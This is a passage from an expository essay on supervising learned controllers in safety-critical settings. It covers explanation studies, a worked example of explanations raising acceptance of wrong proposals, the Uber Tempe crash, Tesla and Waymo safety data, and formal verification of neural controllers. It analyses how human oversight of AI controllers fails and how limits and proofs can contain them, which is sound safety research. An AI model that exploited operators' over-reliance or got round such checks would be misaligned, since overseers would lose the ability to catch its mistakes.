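Kaczmarek's *Verifiable Control and Calibrated Trust in Embodied Neuromorphic Agents for Safety-Critical Applications*, a 2026 AAAI workshop paper, reports a much more favourable result. The controller is a spiking neural network, whose units communicate through brief pulses, much as nerve cells do. It drives a simulated lunar rover, and a separate safety program can override it. The network runs one control cycle every 2 milliseconds, so about 1,300 cycles pass while a radio signal travels from the Moon to Earth and back. An operator on Earth can't approve the controller's actions, but can diagnose what has gone wrong when the controller reports an anomaly.

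In the study, 90 participants played this operator and diagnosed anomalies in short recordings of the rover's sensor data. Kaczmarek randomly assigned them to four groups. The control group got no explanations. A second group saw a heat map marking the sensor readings that had contributed most to the network's decision, and a third saw shading over the periods the network had weighted most heavily. The last group got IF–THEN rules from a small decision tree whose output matched the network's in 91% of cases.

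The control group diagnosed 61.2% of the anomalies correctly, compared with 88.5% for the group with the heat map. The other two groups also did significantly better than the control group. The decision tree saved the most effort, cutting the average time from 35.8 to 22.1 seconds and the average workload rating from 68 to 41 out of 100.

These effects are large compared with the 4.7 percentage points that radiologists gained from an X-ray overlay in Senoner and colleagues' study. Diagnostic performance is also closer to the operator's real job than the acceptance ratings from MAHALO.

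But Kaczmarek doesn't report separate results for recordings in which the network was right and those in which it was wrong. If the network had been right 90% of the time, a participant who always believed it would have scored 90%, slightly more than the heat-map group. The average score therefore doesn't show whether the explanations helped participants to diagnose the rover's problems or only persuaded them to agree with a good network. The first is quite plausible, because the heat map points to particular readings that a person can check.

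The trust ratings don't show whether trust was calibrated, meaning high when the network is right and low when it is wrong. Kaczmarek presents the rise in ratings from 2.8 to 4.5 out of 5 as calibrated trust. The paper sets out to measure calibration error, but it reports only ratings averaged over both cases.

### More acceptance, fewer mistakes and more harm

In a hypothetical example, a controller makes 1,000 proposals to an operator, 900 right and 100 wrong. Without explanations, the operator accepts 80% of the right proposals and 50% of the wrong ones. With explanations, these figures rise to 95% and 70%. In both cases, when the operator overrules the controller, the operator's own choice is wrong 30% of the time.

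| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right proposals accepted | 720 | 855 |
| Wrong proposals accepted | 50 | 70 |
| Proposals overruled | 230 | 75 |
| Operator's own mistakes | 69 | 22.5 |
| Total mistakes | 119 | 92.5 |

The explanations reduce total mistakes by 22% because the operator overrules fewer good proposals. However, the operator now catches only 30 of the controller's 100 mistakes, instead of 50.

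In general, the change in mistakes per proposal is

p · Δw · (1 − e) − (1 − p) · Δr · e

where p is the share of proposals that are wrong, Δw and Δr are the increases in acceptance of wrong and right proposals, and e is the operator's error rate when overruling. Here this is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.7 − 0.9 × 0.15 × 0.3 = −0.0265, or 26.5 fewer mistakes in 1,000 proposals. If the controller were wrong only 2% of the time, the explanations would reduce total mistakes even more, by about 41 per 1,000, although the operator would still catch only 30% of the controller's mistakes.

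If the operator's own mistakes waste some energy while the controller's uncaught mistakes damage equipment, the 20 extra bad proposals may outweigh the 46.5 mistakes avoided. The explanations break even when an uncaught mistake does about 2.3 times (46.5/20) as much damage as one of the operator's own. If it does ten times as much, the explanations increase the total damage by 27%.

The total number of mistakes may be a fair measure of supervision in a greenhouse or an office building. In a hazardous plant, operators mainly need to catch the rare action that could injure someone, and explanations that make them more inclined to agree with the controller could reduce their chance of catching it.

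### What experiments on other tasks have found

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?*, had people judge the sentiment of reviews and answer law-school admission questions with help from an AI system that was about as accurate as they were. The system's advice improved their results. Adding explanations didn't improve them further, but it made people more likely to accept the advice whether or not it was correct. Kaczmarek cites this paper to support the view that transparency can improve the performance of people and AI together, but its main result on explanations is evidence against that view.

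*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern with a language model. In an experiment with 308 people, explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model also provided sources or when the explanation contradicted itself, both of which give a person something to check.

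Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). People working with AI did better than people alone, but on average they did about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Adding explanations made no significant difference.

People and AI together tended to do better than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI, and worse when the AI was more accurate. This is a problem for supervised mode, since a company usually installs a learned controller because it outperforms the operators, as at Yokkaichi. Their interventions might therefore lower average performance. The operators could still be worth having if they prevented one serious accident, but these experiments mostly measured ordinary accuracy, so they can't be used to estimate how often operators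 prevent such accidents.

### Making checks cheaper

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) found conditions in which explanations did reduce over-reliance. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* reports five studies in which 731 people looked for the exits of mazes with help from a simulated AI. The researchers proposed that people weigh the effort of checking the AI against the effort of doing the task themselves and the consequences of being wrong.

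Explanations made little difference in easy mazes, which people could solve without the AI. In hard mazes, people accepted fewer wrong answers from the AI when its explanation was easy to check, because following a marked path takes much less effort than searching the whole maze. The benefit shrank when the explanations were harder to follow. People also relied less on wrong answers when they could earn more money for being right.

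Fok and Weld (2024) similarly argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation helps people outperform both the AI and their own unaided judgment only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer. A marked path through a maze lets them do this, but a list of the words that led a program to call a review positive doesn't, because the reader still has to judge the review.

The air traffic results fit this account fairly well. MAHALO used conflicts between two aircraft, and most of Hurter and colleagues' participants said they didn't need advice for conflicts that simple. In harder conflicts they were more open to advice, but the detailed explanations took too long to read. In Senoner's study, by contrast, the overlay showed radiologists where to look on an X-ray, and checking that area is quicker than searching the whole image again.

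On the heated tank, an operator in advisory mode might receive 32 proposals in a shift. If the operator takes five minutes to work out each setting independently, checking them all takes 160 minutes, a third of the shift. A busy operator will probably skip most of the checks. If an explanation cuts each check to half a minute, all 32 take 16 minutes.

To save that much time, the explanation has to refer to something the operator can check. Suppose the controller proposes turning off the heater because the inflow has stopped, the outlet has closed and the water would go from 63 °C to its 75 °C limit in about 12 minutes at full power. The operator can check this against the two flow readings, the thermometer and their knowledge that the standing water warms by just under a degree a minute. They have no such way to check a SHAP score that attributes 40% of the decision to temperature, even if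 the score is perfectly faithful.

This supports Naagarajan's demands for grounding and testability. It also suggests a further requirement, that an operator can test an explanation faster than they can redo the decision. The experts who rated *Hierarchical Causal Abduction*'s explanations for clarity and trust weren't timed on any comparable task.

Even when an explanation is quick to check, the operator can miss a mistake if it leaves out the relevant fact. If the thermometer reads ten degrees too low, an operator who checks the explanation against it will find that they agree. The independent high-temperature switch would still work because it has its own thermometer.

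### Showing the options instead

Some newer control-room tools give operators several options, or show which actions are safe, instead of explaining a single recommendation. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, by Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, describes GridOptions as the first AI-based decision-support tool in the control room of a power transmission company. It gives operators several plans for relieving overloaded lines over the next 24 hours, with evidence for and against each, and the operators choose a plan and carry it out.

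Leyli-abadi and colleagues argue that the tool's design should discourage both blind acceptance and blind rejection, because it offers several plans instead of a single answer. This is their reason for the design, not a measured result. The maze experiments suggest that the design will work only if comparing the plans takes less effort than picking the first.

Operators have some time to consider explanations. In *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures*, Mussi, Metelli and colleagues (2025) explain that the last time to decide on a grid action is the deadline minus the time needed to carry it out. If an overloaded line will disconnect in 15 minutes and the remedy takes 5, the operator has 10 minutes to read, compare and choose. When planning for the evening, the operator has hours. The article also describes a range of arrangements that railway companies are exploring.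 At one end, systems reschedule trains by themselves while supervisors adjust the priorities. At the other, dispatchers and an AI assistant make decisions jointly and check each other's proposals. The article reports no experiment on which arrangement catches more mistakes.

In air traffic control, a *solution space* display marks the headings and speeds that would keep an aircraft clear of the others. The Maastricht control centre, which handles high-altitude traffic over part of north-west Europe, introduced a tool based on this idea in 2024. MAHALO used the same kind of diagram as its middle level of explanation, to accompany a recommendation, whereas Maastricht controllers use it to find their own solution. Staying active in the decision should help them keep their situation awareness, although they may choose less efficient routes than an optimiser would.

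In *Solution space path planning*, Zou, Lyu and Borst (2026) extended the idea to routes with several turns. The fastest version of their program finds a conflict-free route in 3.2 milliseconds on average, so a controller could try alternatives and see the results immediately. The program uses an ordinary search rather than a neural network, and an engineer can trace each step. Zou and colleagues distinguish this from controllers understanding the program, which they didn't test.

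Learned systems are still some way from taking over air traffic controllers' decisions. No system in operation makes these decisions automatically, according to *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026). Carvell and colleagues worked with NATS, which runs air traffic control in the UK, to adapt the exam for trainee controllers to test AI programs. Instructors watch a program handle three previously unseen half-hour simulations and grade its safety, planning and control of the aircraft. The first two programs tested were a set of rules and an optimiser.

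The instructors judge the program by watching its behaviour, much as they would judge a trainee. In one trial of the grading method, at least seven instructors independently graded each of 19 recorded runs, some by trainees and some by programs. Researchers could use the same recordings to help measure supervision by inserting known mistakes and counting how many the instructors caught with and without explanations. MAHALO and the spiking-network study did not make this comparison.

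The course also teaches trainees to give instructions that keep aircraft apart even if the controller becomes distracted and gives no further instruction. This practice would make any controller easier to supervise. For example, trainees clear an aircraft to climb only to a level 1,000 feet below another aircraft, instead of letting it climb through the other's height and planning to turn it away in time.

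The equivalent on the heated tank would be a heater command that expires after ten minutes unless the controller renews it. Ten minutes at full power warms the standing water by less than 10 degrees, so a command given at 60 °C can't heat it to 75 °C. An operator who didn't understand what the controller was doing could stop the controller and know that the heater would turn off within ten minutes.

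## Automated driving: supervised by a driver or driverless

Driving is the strongest case for replacing the human supervisor. Waymo's robotaxis carry passengers with nobody at the wheel and injure people far less often than human drivers on comparable streets. In cars that need a driver to watch the software, the driver's attention is a known weak point.

Driving software has three jobs. Perception turns data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) into a picture of the road and the objects on it. Prediction estimates where those objects will go, and planning chooses the car's path. Neural networks took over perception first and now do much of the prediction. Planning long relied mostly on hand-written rules and optimisers, but networks increasingly do that job too.

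Companies differ in how much they rely on a single neural network. Tesla describes its driver-supervised system as one network that turns camera images into steering and pedal commands. Waymo uses lidar and radar as well as cameras. It has described large networks that propose paths and a separate program that checks a path before the car follows it. A single network may give engineers fewer intermediate results to examine, such as a predicted path for each pedestrian, although they can train it to produce these too.

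### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road away from any crosswalk. The software was driving at about 44 mph, and an operator in the driver's seat was supposed to watch it and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated, and the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data and cameras:

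| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 | The operator looks down |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg; the software classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object, not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle, not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle, travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | Bicycle, not moving |
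| 2.5 | Bicycle, travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, directly in the car's path; the software holds back braking for one second |
| 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | The software sounds an alert and starts to slow the car gently |
| 0.02 | The operator turns the steering wheel |

Whenever the software reclassified an object, it discarded the object's earlier positions. It therefore treated one person walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects, most of them stationary. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

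When the software finally recognised the danger, the car was travelling at 19.3 metres per second and was about 22 metres away. Stopping in that distance requires a deceleration of

v² / 2d = 19.3² / (2 × 22.3) ≈ 8.4 m/s²

Uber had limited the software's braking to 7 m/s². If an emergency called for harder braking, the software waited one second in case it was a false alarm or the operator took over. It didn't alert the operator when this delay began. If it still couldn't avoid the crash after the delay, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently instead of braking hard to reduce the impact.

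Police found that the car could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road, so full braking 1.2 seconds before impact might have almost stopped it. The car came with Volvo's emergency braking system, but Uber switched this off while its own software drove, partly because the two companies' radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, Volvo's system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

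The operator streamed a television show on a phone for the whole trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the phone. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond.

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was that the operator, distracted by her phone, failed to monitor the road and the software. It lists Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. It also lists the pedestrian's crossing and the state's insufficient oversight of testing.

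The operator had at least three weeks of training, which covered jaywalking pedestrians, and had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving. But she was alone in the car. Until the autumn of 2017, Uber had put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record events. It then gave both jobs to one person so that it could run more cars. Supervisors rarely checked the videos of operators, but over eleven months their checks found 18 operators using phones.

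### What an explanation could have done

By the NTSB's braking estimate, a driver had to brake about two seconds before impact to stop in time. Half a second before that, a faithful explanation would have been something like "There is a bicycle travelling along the next lane, so the car is keeping its speed." This takes about five seconds to say aloud and, worse, would have reassured the operator, because it accurately reports the software's mistaken reason. The software had no correct reason to report until 1.2 seconds before impact, when a driver could no longer stop in time.

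An attentive operator could have seen Herzberg through the windscreen without needing an explanation, but an inattentive one might have responded to an alarm. In the simulations, Volvo's collision warning sounded 2.5 seconds before impact. That would have left the operator only half a second to react in time to stop, though a slower reaction could still have reduced the impact. An alarm for repeated changes of classification could have sounded earlier, perhaps 4.2 seconds before impact. But if the software often reclassified harmless objects, the operator would soon have learned to ignore the alarm.

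Explanation was much more useful after the crash. Investigators could see when the software lost track of Herzberg and why it didn't brake. Uber changed the software so that it kept an object's earlier positions after reclassifying it, allowed for jaywalking, and no longer held back braking. Uber also left Volvo's emergency braking on. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told investigators that the new software would have started controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact.

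People had written the rules that discarded the earlier positions and delayed the braking. An engineer could have found and questioned them before the crash without interpreting a network's weights. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators regularly met jaywalkers. A review of how the software had handled those jaywalkers might have exposed the problem, much as the engineers at Yokkaichi sent their controller back for training when they couldn't explain its behaviour.

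Explanations can help a driver when they arrive before the action. In *Why did my car just do that?*, Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2015) put people in a driving simulator with a car that braked automatically and gave a spoken message just beforehand. Drivers who heard only what the car was doing ("The car is braking") drove poorly. Those who heard only the reason ("Obstacle ahead") drove better and liked the messages more. Those who heard both drove most safely but had more negative feelings. Because the car was braking for real hazards, the experiment shows that a two-word reason can help drivers cope with a correct action, but not that it would help them notice a car failing to brake.

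### Cars that a driver supervises

Tesla's Full Self-Driving is the best-known system that steers, brakes and changes lanes while the driver remains responsible for supervising. General Motors and Ford also sell supervised systems. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, warns in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the monotony of supervising can make drivers less attentive and that many drivers trust the technology too much. The NTSB had already named driver inattention and overreliance on automation in the probable causes of two Tesla crashes, at Williston, Florida, in 2016 and Culver City, California, in 2018.

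The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation in October 2025 into 2.88 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving. Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026) reports that NHTSA was reviewing 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. In six of the crashes, a car entered a junction on a red light and hit another vehicle. A red light is among the easiest things for a supervising driver to check, and an explanation of the software's decisions would not make it easier. If the software was driving in those six crashes, the drivers failed to correct it.

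More cases followed in 2026. TechSpot's *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home* (2026) reports a federal investigation of a crash in Texas that killed a person inside a house. The driver told sheriff's deputies that driver assistance was on. In another crash, a Tesla crossed a highway median and killed a man. Lambert's *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (2026) reports that Tesla's data show its driver assistance was engaged, but part of the data is redacted. Outsiders need the full record to determine whether the system caused the crash, because being engaged doesn't prove that it did.

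Tesla publishes crash rates for miles driven with its software on. These rates measure the software and the driver together, on the roads where drivers choose to use it. Suppose the software makes a mistake that would cause a crash every 10,000 miles, and drivers catch 99% of these mistakes. The cars would then crash once every million miles with drivers supervising, and a hundred times as often without them. Such figures can show that a supervised car is safe to use, but not that it is ready to drive alone.

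### Waymo's safety record

Waymo's cars have no driver to catch mistakes, so their crash rate is better evidence about the software than the crash rate of supervised cars. Waymo counted 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026 in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Its cars were in 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers. Over that distance, they were in about 182 injury crashes, while average drivers would have been in about 1,023. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, the figures are about 3 and 58.

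The company counts every such crash, whoever was at fault. It takes the human rate from police records for the same areas, leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the parts of a city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human rate because drivers don't report about 32% of injury crashes. Without this correction, the human rate would be 3.77 × 0.68 ≈ 2.56, and the reduction would still be 74%.

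IIHS checked the comparison independently. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the crash reports and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They found 68% fewer such crashes than for human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. They also found 81% fewer injury crashes, which is very close to Waymo's own figure.

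The results differ considerably between cities, however. In San Francisco, Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes, its largest reduction among the three cities where it has driven most. IIHS found only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes there, compared with 76% fewer in Phoenix. The two analyses cover different years and kinds of crash. IIHS also compared the cars with drivers across the whole urban area, which may be unfair to cars that spend more time on busy central streets. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests another possible reason, which is that standards for what counts as police-reportable are inconsistent.

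Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, complains that crash data for driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data for human drivers. Teoh and colleagues partly agree, noting that their judgements were subjective and that reading every report won't be practical as fleets grow. Other robotaxi companies publish little or no mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. Waymo's good record is therefore little evidence about the safety of driverless cars in general.

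Streetsblog USA also considers human drivers too low a bar. The average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, and a careful driver would do better. Waymo acknowledges that it can't calculate a comparable crash rate for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles they drive. But it cites an insurance study, over 25 million miles, in which its cars had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than recent-model cars driven by people. This suggests that modern safety equipment explains little of the difference. The chief executive of GHSA, an association of state highway safety officials, makes the opposite complaint in its *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, objecting that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while accepting a terrible human record.

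The most useful test of whether Waymo's software can replace a supervisor would compare the software alone with the same software supervised by an attentive person at the wheel. The public data don't allow this comparison. Of the 89 Waymo crashes that IIHS judged reportable, 25 happened with a person supervising, but Waymo doesn't publish how many miles it drove that way. A supervisor might prevent some crashes and cause others by taking over unnecessarily. The record does show that a driverless car can be much safer than the ordinary drivers it replaces, at least on city streets, but 271 million miles are still too few to compare deaths.

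### The freeway ban

*California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 on 5 November 2026. In a separate incident, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic on Highway 280. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the department pointed to repeated incursions into construction zones despite corrective actions. Waymo replied that the Route 101 incident caused no collisions or injuries.

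Waymo then stopped freeway driving in the rest of the country too (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). It had offered freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The California halt was the company's second there in a year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Days later, Waymo issued two safety recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for traffic that people direct by hand (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*).

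The 82% figure compares driving on surface streets and counts only crashes, so it is consistent with the ban. A fleet can have an excellent crash record and still behave dangerously in a situation that is rare in the data. Three cars made the same mistake in the same place, which is a risk when every car runs the same software. Human drivers also enter closed lanes, but one driver's error doesn't make the next driver more likely to repeat it.

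An attentive person in the car could probably have helped here. Cones, barriers and police cars are visible from a distance, and slowing down or changing lanes takes less precise timing than braking for a pedestrian. But it is hard to stay attentive after thousands of uneventful miles.

### People outside the car

When a Waymo car encounters an unusual situation, it can contact a remote agent employed by the company, who gives it additional information about its surroundings. For example, an agent might tell a stopped car how to get past a blocked lane. The software continues to do the driving. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, in *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, describe the service as having no human driver "either in the vehicle or remotely".

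Remote agents can't replace an emergency driver. If an agent needs five seconds to look at the cameras and answer, a car at 44 mph travels almost 100 metres in that time. Remote help also depends on the car detecting that it needs help, and a car that classifies a closed lane as open won't request it.

Tesla began running a small number of Cybercabs commercially in Austin in September 2026. These cars have no steering wheel or pedals, so a passenger can't take over. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) opened an audit of how Tesla certified them under federal safety standards. A month later, NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) opened a review of a petition about Tesla's robotaxis. Someone outside the system had noticed the alleged speeding, and the petition included three videos but no reports of crashes.

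Driverless cars still depend on human judgement. Remote agents answer questions, other staff monitor the fleet, and engineers and regulators review incidents and decide where the cars may drive. These people need explanations of what the software did. To fix the construction-zone problem, an engineer has to know whether the software failed to detect the cones or detected them but misinterpreted them. A false explanation could lead engineers to install the wrong repair in every car.

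But this loop differs from the one in Naagarajan's essay because the reviewers work after the drive and supervise the fleet's behaviour over weeks, while the cars run in unattended mode. An explanation for the reviewers can take hours to prepare, so latency matters much less and faithfulness matters more. Review isn't a guarantee either. California acted because incursions continued after Waymo's earlier corrections.

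### What driving can teach plant operators

When a plant process can become dangerous within seconds, protection has to act automatically, because an operator can't read an explanation of a compressor's setpoint every five seconds, just as a driver can't read one while a pedestrian is crossing. Rare failures also pose the same problem in plants as in cars. A control-room operator who has watched a controller work for years has the same reason to stop checking it as a driver has after thousands of trouble-free miles. But many plant decisions are much slower than driving, and the Tempe crash provides little evidence about whether an explanation could help an operator who has fifteen minutes to review a setpoint.

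Cars also lack a simple safe state. A high-temperature switch can cut the power to the heated tank, but a car at freeway speed can't safely shut down in the middle lane. Even stopping and then pulling over can go wrong. In 2023 a Cruise robotaxi hit a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. It stopped, then dragged her along the road as it tried to pull over. A car therefore needs working software to reach safety, while many plants can rely on a separate device that needs almost no information about the controller. With such a device, a plant's owner can remove the constant supervisor with less risk, or keep one without expecting them to intervene within a split second.

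Plant operators also usually have control-room training, a colleague on shift and a procedure for handing over after a few hours, while a Tesla owner has none of these. The Uber operator was trained, but her employer had removed her colleague and seldom checked on her. If a plant cuts its night shift to one person watching a reliable controller, that person's working conditions would therefore be closer to those before the Tempe crash than the difference in equipment suggests.

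Waymo could measure its injury rate because its cars drive millions of miles a week on similar streets. A distillation column has no fleet of near-identical copies, and even four years without a serious accident, as at Yokkaichi, can't show that such accidents are rare. The statistical argument for driverless cars therefore isn't available for most plants.

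## Proof, run-time limits and oversight rules in aircraft and industrial plants

If a plant's engineers can't collect enough operating history to show that accidents are rare, they might instead prove that its controller can't cause them, or enforce limits that the controller can't cross. On this view, safety depends on the proof and the limits, and explaining the controller's decisions matters less. By contrast, Liu and Xu (2025) argue in *Human-controllable AI* that people can intervene effectively only if they understand how a system makes its decisions.

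The disagreement is partly about which failures matter most. A proof covers hazards that someone wrote down in advance, while a person may be able to handle one that nobody foresaw.

### A proof for one neuron

Formal verification proves mathematically that a controller keeps a stated property for every state in a stated range. Testing usually can't establish this. Even a very large set of random simulations leaves the inputs between the tested points unchecked, and a network may fail at one of them (ESA, *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controllers*, 2024).

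Suppose a single neuron controls the heater of the tank:

u = max(0, 670 − 10T)

Here T is the water temperature in °C and u is the power in kilowatts. The neuron gives 70 kilowatts at 60 °C and nothing from 67 °C upwards. The inflow has stopped and the outlet has closed, so each kilowatt warms the standing water by slightly less than 0.01 °C a minute. We can safely round this up to 0.01, because that only overstates the heating. If the controller decides once a minute, the temperature at the next decision is at most

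T(next) = T + 0.01u

We want to prove that water between 60 and 75 °C never goes over the 75 °C limit.

The first step bounds the neuron's output. Over this range, 670 − 10T lies between −80 and 70, so u lies between 0 and 70 kilowatts. The second step bounds the next temperature. The highest T is 75 and the highest u is 70, so the next temperature is at most 75 + 0.7 = 75.7 °C. This bound is over the limit, so the proof fails.

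But the neuron never outputs 70 kilowatts at 75 °C. The calculation combined the highest temperature with a power that the neuron chooses only at the lowest one. Splitting the range in two solves the problem:

- Between 60 and 67 °C, the power is at most 70 kilowatts, so the next temperature is at most 67.7 °C.
- Between 67 and 75 °C, the power is zero, so the temperature doesn't rise.

Either way, the water is still at or below 75 °C a minute later. If we ignore heat loss, it is also still at or above 60 °C, so the same argument applies to every later minute.

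Verifiers for large networks similarly work through the network layer by layer to bound its output, and split the problem when the bounds are too loose. Each neuron of this kind can be on or off, so a network with 300 of them has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros. A good verifier rules out nearly all of these without checking them one by one.

The proof also depends on its assumptions, including that the thermometer is accurate. If it reads ten degrees too low, the neuron keeps heating until the water is at 77 °C, even though the proof's arithmetic is correct.

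### Lyapunov certificates

The proof shows that the water won't get too hot, but not that it will return to its setpoint. If the inflow stopped, the neuron would warm the water to nearly 67 °C, and it would stay at that temperature.

Engineers use a Lyapunov function to prove that a system returns to its target. The function, V, assigns a number to each state, rather like height in a valley. If V falls at every step, the system must end up at the bottom. For a target state x*, a policy π and a plant model f that gives the next state, the conditions are

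V(x*) = 0, and V(x) > 0 for every other x

V(f(x, π(x))) < V(x) for every x except x*

For the tank with its normal inflow, we can try V = (T − 60)². Suppose the water is at 64 °C. The neuron gives 30 kilowatts, which adds 0.29 °C over the next minute, while the cold inflow takes away 0.73 °C. The water cools to about 63.55 °C, and V falls from 16 to 12.6. V also falls from every temperature between 57 and 75 °C except those very close to 60, so the water settles near its setpoint.

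If the inflow stops, V rises from 0 to almost 49 as the water warms from 60 to 67 °C. The certificate no longer holds, although the water is still well below its safety limit. In *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, Fink, Adiego and colleagues explain that a related tool, the barrier function, proves only that a system stays inside its safe bounds.

A suitable Lyapunov function V is hard to find for a neural controller, so researchers often train a second network to serve as one, which they must then verify. In *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), Li, Zhong and colleagues show how to do this with α,β-CROWN, a widely used verifier. The Lyapunov conditions are inequalities over a range of states, so the verifier bounds them and keeps splitting the range until it has determined whether they hold in every part.

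Mobility Engineering Technology's *Creating and Verifying Stable AI-Controlled Systems in a Rigorous, Flexible Way* reports that researchers at MIT and elsewhere used α,β-CROWN to certify neural controllers for a hovering drone, a pendulum and a vehicle following a path. All three systems were simulated. The team still wants to extend the guarantee to disturbances such as strong gusts of wind.

### How far verifiers reach

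α,β-CROWN again came first in the yearly competition for neural network verifiers, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample, an input that breaks the property, in 1,182. Vibecheck, which two people built in two months with an AI coding tool, was a close second.

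The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters, but it classifies images, and the properties concern changes to the pixels of particular images. The control problems are far smaller. One set contains safety certificates for systems with two to six state variables, and its networks have 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. These certificates are much harder to verify because they must hold over the whole range of states, not just around one example.

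Another set concerns the stability of a neural controller for a drone that moves in two dimensions. A small network approximates the drone's physics, so a proof of stability applies only to that approximation. Someone still has to show that the approximation is close enough to the real physics.

Each new state variable multiplies the space a verifier has to cover. If it had to divide each variable's range into 100 parts, two variables would give 10,000 boxes and six would give a trillion. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that cuts the running time for Lyapunov problems by more than half, but a saving of that size doesn't offset the addition of even one variable. These tools may be able to handle a greenhouse model with four state variables, but they almost certainly can't handle the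 controller of the crude oil unit at Kawasaki, which uses up to 930 sensors.

Verifiers can also be wrong. In 2026 the organisers counted one result from α,β-CROWN and 94 from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. The organisers would eventually like every verifier to produce a proof that a separate program can check. That seems reasonable to require for a hazardous plant, since otherwise the safety case depends on large, complicated software that few people at the plant could inspect.

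### ACAS Xu: safe answers and unsafe flights

Much of this research began with ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It advises a remote pilot to turn left or right, weakly or strongly, or reports that the aircraft is clear of conflict. Its developers worked out the best advice for each situation in advance and stored it in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft computers. Researchers then trained 45 neural networks, which together take up less than 3 megabytes, to imitate the table. Each network has 300 neurons and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds.

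*Reluplex* (2017) introduced a verifier and used it to check ten properties of these networks. One property was that a network should never report "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead and coming closer. The verifier proved this for all 42 networks tested. It also proved a property about distant, slower aircraft for 41 networks, which took about 110 hours in total, but timed out on the remaining four. In the 2026 competition, verifiers had 116 seconds for each ACAS Xu problem.

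Some properties failed. One failed in 35 of 36 networks, but the fault was in the property. The researchers decided the behaviour was acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice. Another counterexample confirmed a real disagreement between a network and the table, which the researchers planned to correct by retraining.

Each of the ten properties concerns a single piece of advice, but whether two aircraft collide also depends on how they move and what the network advises a second later. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) therefore argues that a safety guarantee has to include the aircraft's dynamics.

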